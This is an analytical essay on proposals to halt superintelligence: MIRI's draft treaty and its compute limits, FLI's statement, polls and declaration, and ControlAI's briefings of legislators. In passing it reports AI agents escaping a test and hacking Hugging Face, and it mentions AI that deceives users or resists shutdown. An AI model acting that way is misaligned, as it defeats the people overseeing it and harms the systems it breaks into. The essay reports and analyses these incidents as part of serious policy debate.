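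It is hard to say how much of this movement the campaign caused. Its organisers report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They also say that the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop, but this is weak evidence of consensus because the same people convened them all. The leaders who signed in September pointed instead to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real computer networks. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Türk's use of the phrase "red lines" is a better sign of the campaign's influence, though a small one.

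Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch objects to the whole approach. He told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that Europe and the United States could use existing laws, including those against hacking, to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This would probably be faster, but it would not bind developers outside those jurisdictions, and governments could do both.

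### What a treaty would contain

The most detailed design comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI, and its appendix contains a full draft of the agreement.

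The draft controls computation first. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The threshold for the ban is one hundredth of the computing threshold in California's SB 1047. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. People could keep using existing models.

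To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the monitored chips to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

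The draft also restricts research, a step Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence.

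The coalition would begin with export controls against countries that stay outside it, covering chips and the machines that make them. It would respond to a violator with diplomacy, then economic sanctions, and then unspecified "other means" to disrupt the project. The restrictions would end when alignment research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed on methods that work, which could take decades.

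### One training run under the draft

A company training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would need about 2.9 million chip-hours, or two months on 2,000 chips. This assumes the rate used earlier for a leading 2024 chip, 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour.

The company would have to keep those 2,000 chips in a monitored facility. It could not do the run, because the run is four times over the limit, but it could still offer the original R1 to customers.

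The company might then cut the plan to 5 × 10^23 operations, which would take the same chips about a week. That falls in the middle band, so the company would apply for approval. Inspectors would check that it used only approved training methods. If they found a new algorithm, they would treat it as evidence of forbidden research, even though the run was within the size limit.

The company might instead cheat by secretly using 16 chips. The full run would take 20 years on those chips, and reaching the 10^24 limit would take five. But they would pass 10^22 operations, where approval becomes compulsory, in 19 days. The chip limit therefore protects the upper threshold well but does little to protect the lower one. A richer cheat could buy 50 such sets for about $25 million and try to link them. If the links worked perfectly, which they would not, the 800 chips would reach the upper limit in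 37 days. Preventing that depends on tracking who buys chips.

### Two other plans

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* was read by Vice President JD Vance, published a less drastic plan in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, the six-author plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would keep working towards it, slowly and in the open.

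Around the same time, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued in the online magazine Persuasion that the United States should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify".

| | MIRI's draft | AI Futures plan | ControlAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | The race; development continues slowly | Development of superintelligence |
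| For how long | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | No end date |
| Who verifies | Coalition inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence | The parties to the deal, with outsiders checking companies' work | Member states |

Miotti's ban is the simplest to explain but the hardest to apply as written, because inspectors cannot find superintelligence before it exists, and finding it afterwards would be too late. A workable ban would need to limit something measurable instead, such as computation, as MIRI proposes.

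The other two plans conflict over research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures plan, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Taken literally, that includes training methods, and publishing those would help anyone outside the deal catch up. MIRI wants to stop people from developing such methods.

They also disagree about how long to wait. A fixed date is easier for governments to accept, and 2040 leaves more than a decade for safety work. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not rely on it, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and systems strong enough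 to solve it may already be dangerous.

### Would China take part?

MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Every version of the treaty therefore needs China to join, and the usual objection is that China would refuse, or would sign and cheat.

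Chinese and Western scientists have found it fairly easy to agree. Senior researchers from both sides meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and in their 2024 Beijing statement they called for several red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human oversight. The Chinese signers of the 2025 call include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, signed as a company. This support shows that the idea is respectable in China, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

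The governments' behaviour is better evidence, and it only partly fits the objection. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the American and Chinese positions as opposite. In public, at least, the refusal came from the United States. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up America's technological lead, and the country in front has more to lose by stopping. China's warm words at the UN also committed it to nothing, and it stayed out of both the leaders' call and the Paris Call.

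The United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents that same week. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* had reported that senior officials from both sides met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. These contacts and Kratsios's speech suggest that Washington is more open to a direct arrangement with Beijing than to a UN institution. MIRI's design, with its two-member council, would suit that preference better than the red-lines campaign does.

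An agreement to talk about accidents is very far from an agreement to allow inspections. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but the Soviet Union did not accept intrusive inspections of its missile sites until a 1987 treaty. Scher and colleagues know this history and propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building. But their case for a treaty rests on the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, in which case a process that takes 24 years would be useless.

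The red-lines organisers point to the treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons as another route, since smaller states wrote them without the largest military powers. The landmine treaty worked because each country that signed gave up its own mines. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

### Cheaper training and hidden projects

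Better algorithms weaken any limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years and would fall below the monitoring threshold a few months later. The 16 chips in the back room could then train it in under three weeks.

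This is the reason for the ban on research, and a good one if the ban works. A single discovery can also produce gains above the trend. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. An approach to AI that needs few chips would defeat the scheme altogether. Miotti concludes that governments must act within a few years, while the necessary equipment is still large and traceable.

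He has a point about the equipment. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and data centres that use as much power as a small city are visible from space. All of this makes a large secret project difficult, but it helps less against a government that already owns the chips. MIRI's paper accepts that voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each side would assume the other was hiding some chips.

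Past weapons treaties have a mixed record. The red-lines organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Miotti notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nine countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and he says a single superintelligence could be enough to end humanity, so an AI treaty would have to do better than the nuclear one.

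Scher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but say that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also say that the political will does not exist. Their scheme assumes that the models already in use are safe enough to keep running. They write that if someone had trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, or do much of AI research by itself, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures. Agents built on existing models carried out the hacking of Hugging Face. Although that was not a catastrophe, it makes the assumption look weaker than it did when they drafted the paper in 2025.

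### Who checks the enforcers

A body that can find every large stock of chips, approve training runs and question researchers could also be used to spy on opponents or protect favoured companies. MIRI's paper admits that the draft has features a government could abuse. It argues that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. It suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

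That answer will satisfy readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who doubt that it is coming soon would have to accept a definite increase in surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

The two founding powers would also be judging their own compliance. Each would watch the other, which is a real check as long as they remain rivals, but it would not protect a third country if the two agreed to exempt their own military projects or to call a competitor's ordinary research a violation. The council could add members, but the draft keeps the number small so that the council can change the rules quickly. The draft also describes the final stage of enforcement only as "other means", so a state deciding whether to join could not tell whether the worst penalty was a trade embargo or an attack on its data centres.

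## The call to prohibit superintelligence and the coalition built around it

MIRI's draft treaty needs political will that Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has been trying to build some of that will in the United States, first with a 30-word statement in October 2025 and then with more polling, television advertising and a much longer declaration. It won over unions, churches and Trump supporters, partly by talking less about superintelligence.

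### What the 30 words prohibit

FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until two conditions hold. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the familiar definition of superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, as reposted the following March), required only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at 60 percent of tasks and failed at the rest would meet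 the second definition but not the first.

The word "development" is harder to apply, as in ControlAI's proposed ban, because nobody can identify a superintelligence before it exists. If the prohibition covers all work aimed at superintelligence, it covers much of what the leading companies already do, since FLI points out that many of them say superintelligence is their goal. The signers did not commit to MIRI's limit on computation or to any other test.

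The first condition requires scientists to predict the behaviour of something nobody has built. FLI does not specify which scientists count, how large a majority is "broad" or who would declare that a consensus exists. If 70 percent of AI researchers expected a safe result and 30 percent expected a disaster, a pollster might call that a consensus, but engineers would not open a bridge if 30 percent of them expected it to collapse. A small minority could keep the prohibition in place forever if the standard were strict, and researchers employed by the companies could help to end it if the standard were loose.

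Public buy-in could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the public could be American or global. The signers ask only that the prohibition not end before both conditions are met, so a government could keep it in place afterwards without contradicting their request.

### A ban or a safety requirement

Stuart Russell, who signed, wrote that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. Most headlines still called it a ban, including Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* did too,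 though the article quoted Russell's denial further down. Fortune (2025) used "moratorium" instead.

Russell's reading of the statement resembles drug regulation. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and this is not usually described as a ban on new drugs. But the company can develop and test the drug first, and an agency then decides whether to approve it under published standards. The statement calls for prohibiting development itself, and it names no agency or procedure through which a company could get permission.

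FLI also called the statement a ban. Max Tegmark said in the launch release that "experts want to ban it", a few paragraphs above Russell's quotation. FLI's newsletter used the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and its *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* includes a ready-made social media post with the phrase "calling to ban" the reckless development of superintelligence. The headline writers were therefore using FLI's own word, although "ban" by itself leaves out the conditions.

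### Who signed, and who stayed away

FLI launched the statement with several hundred names. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on 22 October, and FLI claimed more than 15,000 by that evening. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 in late October. FLI's October newsletter put the total at "almost 65,000", though its headline didn't match that figure. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, whereas FLI's list of its open letters gives 134,015. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, though signatures from other partners' petitions could explain the gap.

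The best-known signatories came from outside AI. According to Castanet, FLI recruited Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, to appeal to Trump's movement at a time when his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The signatures of Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties, made it harder to dismiss the statement as naive about security.

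The faith leaders included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical who was among Trump's earliest supporters. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral", an argument that computer scientists seldom make and many churchgoers would take seriously. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the musician will.i.am brought publicity. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies", a concern largely separate from extinction. Like the pause letter's signers, these people supported one demand for very different reasons.

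Tegmark said that earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism of AI had now gone mainstream. He wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. He said he felt sorry for them because competition kept them from stopping, and he hoped to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. The names FLI announced include none of the three chief executives who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, though some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed.

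The signatories FLI announced included no one from the Trump administration either. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk, and that the AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. Transformer disclosed that its publisher receives donations from FLI.

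### FLI's polls and their wording

FLI released the statement together with a poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. When asked how it should be developed, they answered as follows.

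| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| "Ambiguous", in the pollsters' classification | 16% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

The first two rows add up to the 64 percent that FLI publicised. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who did not answer "as quickly as possible", including the 11 percent content with normal business and the 20 percent with no clear view. By January the claim seems to have become stronger. Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, recalls Anthony Aguirre of FLI telling a meeting that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. In FLI's own poll, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development.

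The table also gives some idea of what "public buy-in" might require. The 34 percent who want proof of safety first would presumably accept superintelligence once they had it. Together with the 16 percent who already accept it, they make up half the public, even without anyone from the ambiguous group. Meeting the first condition might therefore also meet the second, unless "strong" buy-in means much more than half.

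Bryson Gillette told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and asked them to rate reasons for and against development. But it also told them that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The option of waiting for safety mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a rival country building superhuman AI first, and few people will reject safety if they see no drawbacks to it. Respondents also rated several approaches to regulation separately, so they could agree with all of them. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular, although governments regulate drugs and software very differently.

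Another claim, that people who know more about AI worry more, depends partly on how the pollsters measured knowledge. Among respondents who scored high on the knowledge test, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. But two of the test's 16 correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who follows AI safety closely would know both, so the test probably gave a small advantage to people who were already worried. Respondents who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open than others to unrestricted development.

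FLI's second poll is a plainer example of leading wording. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports answers from 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In the first, power is spread out, companies answer for harm, children and privacy are safe, and AI serves people. In the second, progress is fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 percent to 10. The first vision combines several popular ideas, while the second mentions no benefits of speed, such as cures, cheaper goods or better jobs. In the same poll, 69 percent agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists think it safe, and 9 percent disagreed.

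Independent polls have found the public uneasy but less decided. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, days after FLI's first poll, and found mixed views about AI's implications. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites other surveys. Quinnipiac University found in April 2025 that 44 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 38 percent expected the opposite, while 69 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. YouGov found that 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the public ranks that danger below job losses and damage to human relationships.

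These surveys support FLI's claim that most Americans want more regulation, but they do not test its claim about superintelligence, because none included a question about a prohibition. Different wording might change the answer only slightly. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found slightly lower support on an AI question than an earlier pollster had, and thought its more neutral framing might be the reason. FLI has encouraged independent researchers to repeat its survey, and the most useful version would mention the downsides of waiting.

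### The declaration written in New Orleans

From 26 to 28 January 2026, FLI gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel to write a broader set of principles. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Tegmark had invited them after a trial meeting in Manhattan.

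FLI deliberately left out the AI industry, although Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed its Asilomar Principles in 2017. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that corporate views tend to take over any meeting that companies attend. The participants agreed easily, and even the least popular item in the final text had 94 percent approval. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but FLI's choice of participants may have contributed to the agreement.

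FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March. It has five themes and 33 principles, although Dawn reported 34. The last column of the table lists the partners whose usual work fits each theme best.

| Theme | Principles | What they cover | Closest partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Superintelligence, off-switches, self-improving AI, outside oversight | AI safety groups |
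| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | Monopolies, bailouts, shared prosperity, democratic decisions about work | Unions, progressives |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Family bonds, children, addictive chatbots, labelling of AI content | Churches, parents, teachers |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI, free speech, religious practice, privacy | Conservatives, churches, privacy groups |
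| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability, criminal penalties for executives, safety standards | Parents, consumer groups |

Only one principle names superintelligence, and it repeats the October statement almost word for word, except that scientists must now agree that development "can" be safe and controllable, where the statement said "will". This condition is weaker because a researcher might believe that a careful team could develop superintelligence safely and still expect a company in a hurry to fail.

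The "No Reckless Architectures" principle may restrict companies more than the prohibition on superintelligence. It bars anyone from designing AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Scientific consensus would not lift this rule, and inspectors could apply it to systems far short of superintelligence.

### What each side gained and gave up

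FLI, which has never had members of its own, gained access to organisations that do. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies endorsed a text that includes the prohibition. Five days after the release, FLI announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps. In exchange, FLI devoted most of the text to other people's concerns. The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration, although the preamble to the October statement mentions human extinction.

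Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that her union could have pushed for child safety alone, but that several unions, religious organisations and allies in the other party acting together would put more pressure on legislators. Conservative signers got protection for families and religious practice, and accepted strict liability rules and limits on monopolies that many of them would oppose in other industries.

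Labour got less from the principles than its prominence suggests. The preamble condemns a "race to replace" human workers, but none of the principles mentions collective bargaining or retraining. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute therefore attached its own statement, in which it asked for both, along with copyright and civil rights protections. The principles also don't mention discrimination, a central issue for many progressive critics of AI. They don't include a limit on autonomous weapons either, although Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, remembered the participants agreeing on one. The simplest explanation is that FLI kept only the principles that all the participants could sign.

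*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The individuals include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's consumer AI business, so the industry is no longer entirely absent. The number of organisations is a poor measure of support, because the list includes a sports photography website and a German research network on extraterrestrial intelligence alongside national unions, and CeSIA appears twice. FLI also had to correct a report in The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, when only its Tech Institute, a separate body, had.

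The signers committed only to "the spirit" of the principles, according to the version that the Future of Life Institute dated to the New Orleans meeting. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, added that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Some signers may therefore not want superintelligence prohibited. The same is true of people who signed Ekō's *Sign The Declaration* (2026), a public petition that displays the prohibition among other principles but asks people to agree to a short paragraph about dignity, work and accountability that does not mention it.

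Humans First, which signed the declaration, has already given up on working across party lines. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall, where Allen appeared with an organiser from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the group relaunched itself exactly a month later as "grassroots conservatives" with a Tea Party veteran in charge. Its members may still want the same laws, but legislators will no longer see activists from both parties appearing together.

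### The advertisements

FLI had begun advertising to the public a month before it released the declaration. On 9 February, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the "Protect What's Human" campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, several of which were considering AI laws. News reports such as *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reported $8 million as the campaign's cost, though FLI had given it as a maximum.

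North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertising, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). The two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children on bicycles, carpenters cutting wood and farmers running their hands over wheat. The narrator argues that tools have always made people stronger and faster but "never replaced the people who held them". FLI's announcement does not mention superintelligence. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that he wanted, as a "bare minimum", outside testing before companies release AI systems. He also said that society had a year or two to get the technology under control.

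Tax rules for charities such as FLI probably help explain why the advertisements are so general. Under the spending-based limit, a charity can spend at most $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, far less than this campaign's budget, but advertisements that support safety standards in principle do not count toward that cap. FLI could also tell voters before the midterms that politicians were ignoring them, but not whom to vote for.

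The campaign's argument about replacement is consistent with what FLI says elsewhere, since Aguirre describes the race to superintelligence as a race to replace people. But a viewer in Iowa could agree with all of it without learning that the sponsor wants to prohibit a whole line of research.

### Objections to the prohibition

When the statement came out, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium, and that a moratorium would be difficult to carry out. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. This is a reasonable division of labour, and MIRI's treaty contains many of the missing details. But some signers might drop out once they saw its inspections and research bans.

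Futurism called the mix of signers "staggeringly idiosyncratic". Prince Harry, for example, is not known for expertise in machine learning, and his signature is no evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. It is slightly more relevant to the second condition, because the public does not need technical training to decide what risks it will accept. FLI said it wanted to make opposition visible among "experts and public figures", and famous people do that well. They reveal much less about what ordinary voters think, which is presumably why FLI commissioned polls.

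Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that FLI's efforts would slow innovation and surrender the lead to China, according to Dawn. Aguirre replies that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, so the country that built it first would lose control along with everyone else. If he is right, a country would give up no advantage by holding back, but his argument fails if the winner could control its system. It also doesn't cover ordinary commercial and military AI, which a broadly enforced prohibition might slow down too. FLI says it wants to keep those tools, but whether a prohibition would spare them again depends on where "development of superintelligence" begins.

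The remaining objection is that the statement feeds the hype around AI. Castanet noted that companies exaggerate their products, citing an OpenAI researcher who claimed in 2025 that ChatGPT had solved open mathematical problems when it had only found published solutions. Tegmark agreed that "there's a ton of stuff that's overhyped" but said that AI had still advanced faster in four years than most people predicted. He could have added that a prohibition is an odd way to help companies sell AI. If superintelligence is a fantasy, a ban would harm them only if it were broad enough to cover the models they sell today.

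## Reaching legislators and the public directly

The Future of Life Institute's campaigns drew much of their influence from celebrities and organisations, but two other campaigns depend less on prominent signers. Since late 2024, ControlAI's staff have met legislators individually and asked each to back a public statement on superintelligence. Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026, uses popular YouTube channels to collect signatures for a global slowdown.

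### How ControlAI briefs a legislator

ControlAI started in Britain with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she and her colleagues work.

1. Staff write to legislators of every party, without an introduction, and ask for a meeting.
2. Usually two of them attend. They explain the risk and take questions. Many legislators are surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist shutdown, and that experts do not know how to prevent it.
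3. They suggest what the legislator can do next. García Martínez now raises this early, because one politician interrupted her to ask what he or she was supposed to do about such a huge problem.
4. They ask the legislator to support a short campaign statement in public.
5. Supporters introduce colleagues, write articles, ask ministers questions and propose debates or amendments, often with ControlAI's help.

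García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 to legislators in person. About 42 percent of her sample were members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35 percent sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that about 48.5 percent of briefed politicians who had not already backed the campaign went on to do so. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Their figures come largely from ControlAI.

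The 48.5 percent rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more receptive than those who ignored the email. It also doesn't account for many of ControlAI's supporters, who numbered 125 by 5 May 2026, after a little over 160 meetings. Even if every meeting had been a first briefing, that rate would have produced only about 78 supporters. About 45 others must have signed by email or before their meeting began.

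Few of the supporting politicians signed because of emails from the public. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates brought in 5 to 10 supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, whereas it took about two briefings to gain each supporter.

García Martínez writes that recruitment sped up after the first 40 or 50 supporters and that the message is now spreading "faster and faster". The later totals do not fit this claim well. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December 2025 and reached 125 in early May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the figure at "more than 125" on 30 July. ControlAI may not have updated the number, and it may have lost some supporters in the Scottish and Welsh elections in May.

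### What the supporters endorsed

The British statement is milder than ControlAI's own goal. Supporters note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say specialised AI is useful but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

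Politicians who sign this statement acknowledge that other people fear extinction, but they do not call for a ban on anything. Staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word and takes the 100 signatures as a lesson in ignoring early advice. The advice was wrong, but the word was probably easier to accept because the statement attributes the fear to Nobel laureates.

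Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean large investment in Britain's own AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. That investment could conflict with a campaign to restrain AI, depending on what it funded.

In Canada, ControlAI asked for much more. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, signers want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence, an approach ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has also proposed for the United States. The signers include Liberals, Conservatives, independents and senators, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs.

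AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators supported the campaign when it began. ControlAI's one employee in Canada had met about 100 legislators in nine months, so perhaps a third of those legislators signed. That is lower than the British rate, as one would expect because the Canadian campaign asks for more, but it is better evidence of support for a ban.

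Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the Canadian text but had not endorsed the British campaign, as The Epoch Times clarified in a correction to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. Its reporter had seen Hinton and Yoshua Bengio named on ControlAI's page, which listed them only as signers of the 2023 extinction statement.

### Was it unusually fast?

Lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest in recent political history. Their total of 125 includes about 46 members of the Lords and 32 of the devolved legislatures, but some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. The table uses their figures for MPs only.

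| Campaign | Goal | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

On this measure ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. lgonza starts the count in December, but starting it in September 2024, when García Martínez gave her first briefings, lowers ControlAI's rate to 28 a year. This is still a good result for about three staff working on an issue that few MPs knew anything about. The Big Ask had more than 100 staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. But the government announced a climate bill within 18 months of that campaign's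 launch, and the bill became law in 2008.

ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who do not control the government's agenda. Ministers decide which bills get enough time to pass, and lgonza counts at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Meetings are part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence.

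### Debates, an amendment and a bill

The campaign has been most successful at getting Parliament to talk about superintelligence. The House of Lords debated it twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the first debate by warning that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself from the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what the government planned to do about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

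Some speakers went well beyond the statement. In Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*, one peer urged the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban.

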